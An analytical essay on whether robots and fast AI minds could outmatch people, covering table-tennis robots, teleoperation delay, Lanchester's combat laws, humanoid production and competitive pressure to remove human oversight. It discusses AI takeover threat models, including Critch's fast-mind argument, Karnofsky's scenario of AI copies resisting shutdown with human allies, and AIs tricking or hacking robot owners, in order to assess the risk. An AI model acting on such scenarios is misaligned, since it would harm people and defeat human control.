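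In April 2025, reacting about 11 times as fast as a person wasn't yet enough for Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, to beat professionals. It won three of five matches against elite players but lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won only one of the seven games in those two losses.

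Ace did much better a year later. The table shows its results between February and April 2026, as reported in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
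| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Faster perception can't explain most of this improvement, since Sony had cut the time to detect the ball only from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. The engineers also gave Ace a larger network, more powerful motors, a lighter arm and practice against recorded professional shots. As the shots got faster, Ace had less time to get into position, so the engineers began rewarding early movement during training. Even a robot with a 20-millisecond delay had to anticipate, because the arm takes much longer to move than the computer takes to react. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, said that wherever she hit the ball, the robot seemed to be "already waiting there".

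Ace had advantages besides speed. It measured the ball's spin by following the printed logo, which is a blur to a person. Its opponents couldn't read its mood or intentions, and Hirano and another professional, Mayuka Taira, said this made it hard to play against. Most had never faced it, and in a best-of-three match they had little time to find its weaknesses. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power could break through its defence. The professionals also put far more spin on the ball than Ace could.

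The humanoid robots that played table tennis in Beijing in August 2026 depended even more on a prepared room. They had no cameras of their own and tracked the game through ten cameras mounted around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). Neither they nor Ace could react that well in an unfamiliar building.

### People as plants

The contests test reflexes, but a machine that deliberated much faster than people could have a larger advantage. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has used this possibility to explain why AI could be dangerous. He prefers to start with the general concern that people are extremely slow, because people who hear a specific story about AI destroying humanity tend to think of a way to prevent that story and then stop worrying.

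Transistors can switch about 10 million times as fast as brain cells can fire, so digital minds might one day think 10 million times as fast as people. People would seem as still as plants or rocks to such minds, which might take them apart for materials with little concern. Critch illustrates this with a video of people in extreme slow motion. He tried the argument on about 30 people, and those who saw the video seemed to spend longer thinking of their own ways things could go wrong. This makes the argument persuasive, though not necessarily correct.

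It is relevant here because it doesn't require the machines to be cleverer than people. They only have to reach the same answers sooner.

Critics object that the figure of 10 million, like Bostrom's, compares the speeds of components rather than the speeds of thought. It divides a processor's clock speed, about a billion cycles per second, by a neuron's maximum firing rate, about 100 times per second. But a neuron combines signals from thousands of others, so a transistor does much less in one switch than a neuron does in one firing. If matching one firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, the factor falls to 10,000, though the true number could be higher or lower. Faster computation also uses more power and produces more heat.

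Today's language models are far less than 10 million times as fast as people. One that produces 100 word fragments a second writes about 75 English words a second, about 30 times as fast as people talk. But if it has to write 5,000 fragments of reasoning first, it takes 50 seconds to start answering.

One critic who rejected the larger number still found a factor of 100 entirely plausible and thought the argument mostly survived. This seems right. To a mind thinking 100 times as fast as a person, a five-second pause in a conversation would feel like more than eight minutes. In a war between such minds and people, the people would have less than four days to think for every year of thinking the machines did.

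The more serious objection is that the rest of the world doesn't speed up. A drone can't turn or recharge 100 times as fast because the program flying it runs faster. Someone who takes a day to answer an email still takes a day. People can also make plans away from electronic devices, and a fast mind can't respond to plans it doesn't know about.

Critch's defenders have partial answers to this. A fast mind could talk to thousands of people at once, giving each its full attention, so it could get a lot done while waiting for any one of them. It could also hire people to do physical work. And if waiting for people slows machines down, companies and governments would have a competitive reason to remove people from decisions, even if no machine wanted to.

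Being faster is also not always enough to win, contrary to the assumption behind the comparison with plants. For example, people are vastly faster than bindweed, but gardeners have not eradicated it.

### How much faster thinking speeds up a job

Amdahl's law can also be written in hours. If a job takes a person *C* hours of thinking and then *P* hours of physical work or waiting, a mind that thinks *k* times as fast needs *C*/*k* + *P* hours instead of *C* + *P*. It therefore finishes the job

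(*C* + *P*)/(*C*/*k* + *P*)

times as fast. However large *k* is, the speed-up stays below (*C* + *P*)/*P*. The table applies the formula to three jobs of about eight hours.

| Thinking | Action or waiting | Speed-up with *k* = 10 | With *k* = 100 | With *k* = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 hours | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 8 hours | 1 minute | 9.8 | 83 | 481 |

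For the first two jobs, it hardly matters whether the machine thinks 100 or 10 million times as fast as a person. The dispute about transistors and neurons therefore matters only for work that is almost entirely mental, such as writing software, searching records or planning an attack.

The formula sometimes exaggerates the benefit. If people can do their thinking while they wait for something else, such as concrete setting, faster thinking may save no time.

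It can also understate the benefit, because it assumes that the fast mind takes the same physical steps as the slow one. In the job with two hours of thinking and six of action, a mind with *k* = 100 could do 20 hours of thinking in 12 minutes. If that extra planning let it avoid half of the physical work, it would finish in 3.2 hours, which is 2.5 times as fast as the person instead of 1.3. But planning can't replace some physical work, such as an experiment whose result nobody can predict.

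### The cost of faster movement

A machine could try to reduce *P* by moving faster, but the energy and force required rise steeply. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so moving the same object *k* times as fast takes *k*² times the energy. A drone flying at 100 times its normal speed would have 10,000 times the kinetic energy, and it would need more energy still to overcome air resistance. Covering the same distance in 1/*k* of the time also takes *k*² times the acceleration, and therefore *k*² times the force.

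Suppose a robot moves a 2-kilogram hand half a metre in half a second, speeding up for the first half of the distance and slowing down for the second. This takes an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared and a force of 16 newtons. Making the same movement ten times as fast takes 800 metres per second squared, about 80 times the acceleration of gravity, and a force of 1,600 newtons. The hand's peak kinetic energy rises from 4 joules to 400, so a collision with a person would be far more dangerous. A mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a person will therefore usually have a body that moves at most a few times as fast as a person's.

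### When the faster side wins

Quick reactions matter most when there is little time to act. A glass that falls from a table 0.9 metres high reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds. A person who takes 0.2 seconds to react has 0.23 seconds left to move, while a robot that takes 0.02 seconds has 0.41. If both can accelerate a hand at 10 metres per second squared, the person can reach a glass about 26 centimetres away and the robot one about 83 centimetres away, roughly three times as far. If they had five seconds instead, the robot's reach would be only about 8 percent greater than the person's.

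A tiny lead can also decide the outcome when only the first to act gains anything. In 2010 a company opened a straighter fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area, which saved traders about 3 milliseconds on a round trip. Traders paid a great deal to use it because an order that arrived second could miss the price. A surprise attack can have similar stakes, as in the earlier example where neither side could safely wait.

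Thinking quickly helps most when the work is mostly mental and mistakes are easy to undo, as is often the case in software. In such work, a fast mind could try many approaches before a person had finished considering one. Speed of thought helps much less with building a power station or persuading a parliament, where most of the time is spent on construction or on waiting for other people to decide.

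Speed is also of limited use against defences that don't have to react, such as a locked steel door. Faster reactions won't help a robot get through it. The robot can work out where to cut in a thousandth of the time a person would take, but with the same saw the cutting will take just as long.

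## Whether people using the same machines can match them

A saw cuts just as fast for a person as it does for a robot. Most of what makes a robot strong, fast or sharp-eyed is equipment, and people can buy equipment too. A lorry is far stronger than any person, but nobody worries about that, because people drive the lorries. This suggests an argument that machines' physical advantages don't matter:

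1. A machine's physical advantages lie in its devices, such as motors, cameras and batteries.
2. People can have the same devices.
3. Someone who controls a device through an interface, such as a joystick and a screen, loses little compared with an AI built into it.
4. So an AI with a robot has no important advantage over an equally intelligent person with the same robot.

The claim that the advantages lie in devices is mostly true. Devices can even remove some of the vulnerability that Hobbes thought kept people in check, since a soldier who steers a robot from a bunker 10 kilometres away risks only the robot and can send another. Operators have to sleep, but they can work in shifts. The claim is wrong about speed of thought, which belongs to the mind, unless people also use AI tools that do some of the thinking.

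### Grace on people with AI tools

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, makes a similar argument about mental abilities in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She doubts that autonomous AIs would be radically more capable than people using AI tools. An AI that made pictures on its own would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

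She argues that if the gap is small, people would lose control more slowly and governments could more easily counteract the loss, for example by subsidising human involvement, but she doesn't conclude that people would win.

Grace thinks an autonomous AI might keep three advantages over people using tools. There may be no tool with the same abilities. An autonomous AI also has access to the final goal at every step, while a tool has information only about its own part of the job. And a built-in ability is easier to use than a separate tool. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head can do it constantly while buying groceries, when other people wouldn't bother to take out a calculator. But anyone choosing a mortgage will take one out, and the delay hardly matters. She therefore expects this last advantage to matter most in tasks that are brief, fast and individually unimportant.

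In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace said that a person with tools would probably be less effective than an AI with the same abilities built in, but that it was less clear the AI would have a huge advantage. The advantage might depend on how computing power was divided between the AIs and the tools, some of which could help keep the AIs in check. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work answers her counterarguments, or that a slightly different version of the case for AI risk avoids them.

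Grace's argument is fairly convincing for large decisions, such as where to build a factory. It is weaker for physical contests, which consist largely of quick actions. A drone needs hundreds of minor course corrections a minute, and a pilot can't stop to consult a tool before each one.

### Delay between the operator and the robot

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance. The operator moves, a computer turns that movement into commands, the robot carries them out, and a camera sends back a picture of the result. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) divides the delay into parts. The parts of the robot's body respond at the same time, so only the slowest one the task requires counts towards the total:

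total delay = sending the command + processing it + the slowest body part's response + returning the video.

A team that makes the robot's arm twice as fast may gain almost nothing if the hand or the video is slow. Delay also makes operators overshoot, which does the most harm in fine work. The operator sees that the robot hasn't moved far enough and pushes further while the first command is still taking effect, much as someone overheats a shower by turning the tap again before the warm water arrives.

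The best systems now have short delays. *Teleopit* (2026) describes a humanoid whose operator controls its body and hands while turning their own head to aim its camera. Over Wi-Fi, the parts that the researchers timed responded in about 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. *ExtremControl* (2026) reports a delay of 0.054 seconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds for many existing systems.

ExtremControl then added delay on purpose and repeated each task 10 times. As the delay grew, the operator returned fewer table tennis balls, falling from 80 to 20 percent, and could balance a ball on the bat for only 1.5 seconds, down from 7.3. Stacking cubes took only a third longer, 10.1 seconds instead of 7.6, probably because a cube stays where it is while the operator waits for the picture.

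Slow driving tolerates more delay. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) describes a small experiment in which people steering a wheeled robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. An operator on the same continent can stay below that. But a signal takes at least 200 milliseconds to reach a robot on the other side of the world and return through optical fibre, excluding processing time. A round trip by geostationary satellite takes nearly half a second.

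Better engineering can shorten the interface's delay, but even a perfect interface would leave the operator's own reaction time, which is nearly four times as long as ExtremControl's delay.

In slower work, people often control machines better than programs do. For example, the people who demonstrated plug insertion through a simple gripper did much better than the programs trained on their demonstrations. An AI with equal general intelligence might close that gap, but people can evidently remain skilled when working through an interface.

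### Ten bits per second

Another possible limit is how quickly people can make choices. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely options.

They measure how many different outcomes a person could produce in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. A fast typist writes two words a second, with about five characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces

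2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Mental tasks give similar results. One champion looked at a scrambled Rubik's Cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits, or about 11.8 per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit far more, about 1.6 billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly all of this information.

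Suppose a robot has 30 joints and its controller sends each one an 8-bit command 50 times a second, for a total of 12,000 bits per second. A person limited to 10 bits per second could send only about one command a second, so the robot would fall over immediately.

But the estimate leaves out much of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted by Zimmer (2024) in The New York Times, points out that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He says including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly argues that the figure measures only high-level choices. Someone solving a cube chooses a few turns per second, while the spinal cord, the sense of touch and practised routines control the fingers.

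Even for choices, 10 bits per second is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own table ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

These criticisms matter for teleoperation, because an operator doesn't have to set the joints one by one. A system that copies the operator's movements also uses the operator's unconscious skill. Alternatively, the robot can balance itself while the operator chooses where it goes. If the operator can steer left, right or straight ahead while speeding up, slowing down or holding steady, there are nine options, so each choice carries at most 3.2 bits. Choosing twice a second takes at most 6.4 bits per second.

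A direct connection to the brain might not speed up these choices much. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly to let people communicate with computers faster than their fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, a rate a telephone can already handle. Jiang expects gains at first, from fewer errors and less effort, then diminishing returns because people form new intentions slowly. Jiang notes that nobody has measured whether a faster stream of plans exists inside the brain.

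### How many machines one person can run

The limit on choices matters more when one person runs several machines. Zheng and Meister point out that people do central mental work one task at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

If each robot can work alone for *N* minutes and then needs *I* minutes of a person's attention, one person can run at most 1 + *N*/*I* robots. For delivery robots that work alone for 19 minutes and then need one minute of help, the limit is 20. For drones that need constant steering, *N* is zero and the limit is one.

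In practice the limit is lower, because several robots can need help at once. If ten robots each independently need help 5 percent of the time, two or more will need it at once about 9 percent of the time, even though the operator is idle for more than half of the day. In a fight, all ten would probably need help at the same time.

Waymo's driverless taxis show how many machines one person can support when the machines make most of their own decisions. In early 2026 the company said that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. On average, each car can take up at most about 84 seconds of an assistant's time per hour. The assistants answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car keeps driving itself.

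If each robot could run its own copy of an equally intelligent AI, the AI wouldn't face this limit. A person could match that only by leaving nearly all the decisions to software.

### The remote-controlled robot that ran faster

The Beijing half-marathon of April 2026 came close to a direct test of a person against software controlling the same model of robot. The official winner, one of Honor's Lightning robots, steered itself and finished in 50:26. Another Lightning, under remote control, finished 2 minutes and 7 seconds faster, in 48:19.

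The reason was a rule that multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑* (Sun, 2025) describes the organisers' plan to apply this multiplier and then add any penalties, while self-steering robots would get only the penalties. Li (2026) confirms the multiplier. It turned 48:19 into about 57:59, behind all three medallists. Any multiplier above about 1.044 would have changed the winner.

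Beijing Municipal Government (2025) explained that the adjustment was meant to encourage teams to let their robots steer themselves. It was not an estimate of how much a human operator helps, so the unadjusted times are the ones to compare.

The remote-controlled robot might have been faster still. The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026) reports that it crashed into a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish, and crossed the line less than a minute later after people helped it up. Smithsonian magazine says the winner fell instead, so one of the publications may have confused the two Lightning robots.

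Across the whole field, too, self-steering robots finished almost as often as remote-controlled ones. *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026) reports that 18 of the 102 teams finished with self-steering robots and 29 with remote-controlled ones. About 40 percent of the robots steered themselves, so roughly 44 percent of those finished, compared with 48 percent of the others.

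This is good evidence that controlling a machine through an interface can reduce performance very little, but only for this kind of task. The rules told operators to stay in their vehicles unless they had to get out, so they could follow close behind with little delay. The robot's own software moved its legs and kept it upright, and the operator had little to do but steer. The self-steering robots also had help, since the organisers offered every team assistance with mapping the course and people could intervene in four kinds of situation. Rodney Brooks, quoted in SlashGear's *A Humanoid Robot Raced In The Beijing Half Marathon* (2026), complained that the robots couldn't interact with the world because the course was "all pre-mapped", and asked how many support staff and vehicles had followed them.

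The comparison also includes only one robot of each kind. Honor may, for example, have let the remote-controlled robot run harder because an operator could slow it down if something went wrong.

### Owning a machine and controlling it

A person can match an AI at steering a runner, but not at returning a fast ball over a slow connection. They could still win at table tennis by buying a robot like Sony's and letting its own software control it. Since people can have the same machines, the argument from shared devices may still seem to hold.

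But in that case the person no longer decides where the ball goes. An owner can either keep the decisions and lose speed, or regain the speed by relying on the software. In the argument, "a person with a robot" covers both cases without distinction. If the worry is that a machine might act against people's wishes, pointing out that a person owns it doesn't help much.

How much this matters depends on which decisions the owner hands over. The small network that flew the winning racing drone in 2025 had no goals. Letting it control the motors is like letting a car's anti-lock brakes pump themselves, and the pilot can still choose the destination. Letting a general-purpose AI decide which vehicles to attack would be much riskier, because it could make subtle mistakes that the owner wouldn't notice in time. People can therefore keep up with machines fairly safely if they need only fast reflexes,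 but the risk is much greater if they also need fast judgement.

The people using a machine may also not control its software. A manufacturer that can lock stolen machines remotely can also lock its customers' machines. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. When it reached Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, the people who had it couldn't start it because the dealer had locked it remotely.

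Access is unequal too. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies made about 90 percent of the humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025, so buyers elsewhere depend on Chinese suppliers and their own governments' import restrictions. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. A family with one humanoid may be able to match an AI that has one, but not a company or army that has thousands.

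For now, unequal access hurts AIs more than it hurts most people. Grace points out that power depends largely on what society lets someone do, such as earn wages or hold office, and that the income from an AI's work would probably go to its owner. An AI that can't legally own a robot has to persuade, trick or hack somebody who does to use one. The people most likely to gain power from robots in the near future are those who already own a lot.

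### Why competitors remove people

Those owners may have a reason to take people out of decisions even if they would rather not. Suppose two companies compete for business worth 10. If both keep a person in charge of their machines, each gets 5. If only one removes its person, its machines are faster and cheaper, and it wins 8 while the other gets 2. If both remove theirs, they split the business equally again. But a company without a person in charge also makes mistakes that the person would have caught, and these cost it 2.

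| | B keeps its person | B removes its person |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its person** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **A removes its person** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B keeps its person, A gets 6 by removing its own and 5 by keeping them. If B removes its person, A gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by not. Removing the person is therefore better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both remove their people and get 3 each, although both would have had 5 if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Goldstein and Salib expect between humans and AIs, but here both players are human organisations and the dilemma doesn't require machines to have goals.

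The result depends on *g*, the amount of business a company gains by being the only one without a person (3 here), and *c*, the cost of the extra mistakes (2 here). A company gains by removing the person, whatever its rival does, if *g* is greater than *c*. If the mistakes cost 4, removing the person would bring A 4 instead of 5 if its rival kept its person, and 1 instead of 2 if it didn't, so both companies would keep their people without any agreement.

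A company counts only the costs it pays. If each company's mistakes cost 4 but bystanders bear half, each company counts only 2 and removes its person. The companies end up with 3 each, and the bystanders lose 4 in total. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would change the outcome.

The two could also agree to keep their human operators, but each would have to check that the other was complying, and a machine with an operator can look exactly like one without. International rules on human control of weapons face the same difficulty.

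Zheng and Meister suggest how removing people could become hard to reverse. Engineers designed roads and junctions for drivers who process 10 bits per second. Once the last human driver retires, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands, and people would have to stay away, "just as snails should avoid the highways". This is speculation, and pedestrians would probably object, but that obstacle wouldn't exist in a factory or on a battlefield.

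### Drones and ground robots at war

This pressure should be greatest in war, where the slower side may die. But in Ukraine, broken radio links have often been a bigger problem than slow pilots. Many attack drones lose contact near the target because they fly low and the defenders jam their signals.

One solution is to let software finish the attack. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone steers itself for the last stretch even if it loses the signal. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If that is roughly right, a side that refused to use it would need about four times as many drones to hit the same number of targets, which would make *g* in the game very large.

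But by 2025 both armies were also flying many drones that a pilot controlled through a thin optical fibre, which enemies can't jam. The spool is heavy and the fibre can snag, so the armies were evidently willing to give up some performance for a pilot who could search for targets and tell a real vehicle from a decoy.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 also used many people. President Zelensky said it involved 117 drones, each with its own pilot. The pilots worked remotely over mobile phone networks, and software reportedly took control of some drones that lost their connection.

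Ground robots have also done more to keep people out of danger than to replace their decisions. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots, with no infantry. People were still steering the machines. In 2025 and 2026 ground robots usually carried supplies forward and brought wounded soldiers back, again mostly under remote control.

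Humanoid soldiers are at a much earlier stage. Walia (2026), in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, reports that two days after the Beijing robot games ended, the Chinese army's official newspaper called on researchers to move humanoids from laboratories to military training grounds more quickly, and described them as "combatants". Walia, a robotics researcher, thinks the mechanical problems of humanoids are largely solved. That seems too generous, since the machines needed a padded wall to stop. The more convincing point is that China can now combine motors, gears, sensors, software and factories into one industrial system.

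An article like this could lead another army to start its own programme even if China never deploys its robots, because each side in the game above acts on what it expects the other to do. The article doesn't show that the robots have been deployed, and a drone or a tracked vehicle can already do most military jobs more cheaply than a machine with legs.

### Warehouses and factories

Costs put companies under the same pressure. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents showing that the company's robotics team expected automation to save about 30 cents per item by 2027 and let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans. A rival shipping a billion items a year without such savings would pay $300 million more for the same work.

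Amazon has nevertheless kept people where they add value. Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch that Amazon presented in May 2025, can handle about three-quarters of the kinds of items in the company's warehouses. It signals for a worker when it can't move an item. Removing that worker would save a wage, but the items Vulcan can't move would stay on the shelf.

Tesla filled its car factory with robots, fell far behind its production targets, and removed some of the robots in 2018. Musk called the excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Competition had pushed the company to remove people too early, and then to bring them back once *c* turned out to be higher than expected.

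These jobs may not last, because *c* falls as the machines improve, and the operators are helping to improve them. Companies often pay people to steer robots mainly to record how they do it. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* draws on hundreds of thousands of hours of such recordings, which are meant to train programs to do the same work without an operator.

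## Numbers, manufacture and dependence on human labour

A serious conflict between robots and people would involve many of each, and the side with weaker fighters can win by having more of them. There are about 8 billion people and probably fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so an advantage in single combat matters only if it outweighs that difference in numbers.

### Lanchester's two models of combat

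In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester used two simple models to work out how far numbers can make up for weaker fighters.

One model describes a fight on open ground, where everyone can shoot at anyone on the other side. Suppose *M* machines face *P* people. Each machine disables *a* people an hour, and each person disables *b* machines an hour, so the people lose *aM* fighters an hour and the machines lose *bP*. The sides are evenly matched if both lose the same fraction of their force each hour, because they then run out together. That happens when *aM*/*P* = *bP*/*M*, or

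*aM*² = *bP*².

Under the square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

The ratio *a*/*b* measures how effective a machine is compared with a person. A machine that disables opponents twice as fast as a person does and is twice as hard to disable is four times as effective. On open ground, 2,000 people would match 1,000 of these machines.

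In the other model, called the linear law, each fighter can take on only one opponent at a time, as in a narrow corridor where people at the back can't help those at the front. A machine that is four times as effective wins four duels in five, so the machines lose one fighter for every four people lost, and it takes 4,000 people to match 1,000 machines. The law also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, since a larger force is then easier to hit.

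The table shows how many fighters the winner has left when 1,000 of these machines fight to the finish.

| People | On open ground (square law) | One at a time (linear law) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 866 machines left | 750 machines left |
| 2,000 | Draw | 500 machines left |
| 3,000 | 2,236 people left | 250 machines left |
| 4,000 | 3,464 people left | Draw |

A large advantage in quality matters much less on open ground. If each machine were 100 times as effective as a person, matching 1,000 machines would take 10,000 people on open ground and 100,000 in the corridor.

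Under the square law, a side is also weaker if it can't act together. If 2,000 people attack 1,000 machines in two separate waves of 1,000, 866 machines survive the first wave and 707 survive the second. The same people would have fought the machines to a draw if they had all attacked at once. Machines that coordinated better than people could therefore defeat a human force that should have been large enough to stop them.

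The models leave out terrain, surprise, supplies and fear, and they assume that both sides fight to the last, though most armies retreat or surrender long before then. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that the square law fitted American losses on Iwo Jima well, but later studies of the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes found that neither law fitted them well. The models also treat effectiveness as fixed, but if the people have similar machines of their own, *a*/*b* falls towards 1 and the outcome depends almost entirely on numbers.

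### Karnofsky on outnumbering humanity

Machines might eventually outnumber people, at least if the count includes AIs without bodies. On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained this one could immediately run a great many copies.

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, based loosely on a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. The computing power that trained the AI could then run it for

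10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years in total. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would be equivalent to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, which Karnofsky thinks could quickly raise their number into the billions.

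The figure of 300 million depends on two guesses and is no more reliable than they are. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, there would be 3 million copies, which is closer to the size of a large army than to that of a rival civilisation. The argument could still hold if the number then grew quickly.

Karnofsky argues that we should worry about these AIs even if they had no bodies, just as we should worry about a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the computers, but expects that such a large number of AIs would find some way to protect themselves, for instance with the help of human allies.

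AIs might therefore not need bodies at first, but they would need some later. The people on the other planet could steal money and secrets, but they could not hold a building here without a person or machine inside it.

The argument also assumes that the AIs work together against people, which Karnofsky asks readers to grant for the sake of discussion. Some critics expect the AIs of rival companies and governments to keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if AIs everywhere shared goals that conflicted with people's and were willing to cooperate. That is true, but it means cooperation among AIs matters at least as much as their number. As in Lanchester's model, 300 million AIs divided among many rivals would be much less formidable than 300 million acting together.

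### Learning a skill once

When one robot learns a skill, its owner can copy that skill to every robot with a similar body. Toyota's wheeled robot ELEY learned to fold T-shirts in about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks, according to Minfin's *400 тисяч роботів на заводах Toyota* (2026), and the company plans to share such training data between factories in different countries. If 1,000 people each need two weeks to learn a skill, they need 2,000 weeks of training in total, or about 38 years, whereas 1,000 identical robots need two weeks of training for one robot plus the time to send a file to the rest.

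The first robot may learn very slowly. At a training centre in Liuzhou, China, people guide humanoids through tasks such as packaging noodles. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer 50, according to a Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times, *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). But the next robot of the same model can use those movements without anyone repeating the attempts. A different model may need more training, because movements that work with one robot's hand can fail with another's.

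A stored copy also preserves a robot's experience when its body is destroyed. When an experienced soldier dies, years of practice are lost, but a replacement robot can start with everything the destroyed one had learned and sent back. In a long war, the people's average skill might fall while the machines' rose, so *a*/*b* would grow. A robot that lost its radio link before it was destroyed couldn't pass on what it had learned since. People also pass on lessons through manuals and training, but more slowly and with more lost along the way.

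### How many bodies there are

A robot's software can spread within minutes. For example, a 14-gigabyte program takes about two minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. But each additional copy needs a computer to run on, and each additional robot needs motors, a battery and a frame that somebody has to build.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at 19,100, while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts them at more than 22,000. The research firm IDC counted about 25,000, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped more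 than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. Galbot's G1, for example, has two arms but rolls on four wheels (Xataka, *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas*, 2026). Counterpoint credits Galbot with more than 1,100 robots in those six months, while IDC credits it with about 400.

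In its latest count, Counterpoint found that more than 16,000 humanoid robots were shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). It had counted about 16,000 for all of 2025 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Forecasts for later years vary more than the counts.

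| Source | 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 50,000 | – |
| TechNode | – | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| IDC, in Yeniçağ | – | – | 750,000 |
| BofA, in Khaleej Times | About 20,000 | – | 1.2 million |
| Chinese official, in Khaleej Times | – | Over 100,000 (China only) | – |

TechNode's figures imply that yearly shipments will grow an average of about 1.7-fold a year until 2030, and BofA's imply about 2.3-fold. Both rates are lower than the threefold growth Counterpoint expects for 2026.

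Few of these robots do heavy work. About a third of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment and performance, and another 27 percent into research or producing training data. Manufacturing and warehouses together took about 18 percent, or roughly 4,000 robots. Counterpoint says factory and warehouse use is still at the trial stage and expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027.

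These numbers probably understate how fast companies could build bodies for machines with equal intelligence. Reuters found that Chinese factories can already make more humanoids than customers want, and that government purchases and subsidies support much of the industry. Executives and researchers told Reuters that the main limit was the robots' lack of intelligence. IDC puts the average cost of a humanoid at $29,600, down from $37,000. If such a robot could do half the work of someone paid $40,000 a year, it would pay for itself in about a year and a half, not counting upkeep, and demand would be much higher.

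Even so, current production would not sustain much of a war. The third-quarter total comes to about 174 robots a day worldwide. If 2,000 people each disabled one robot every ten days, they would disable 200 a day, faster than the factories could replace them.

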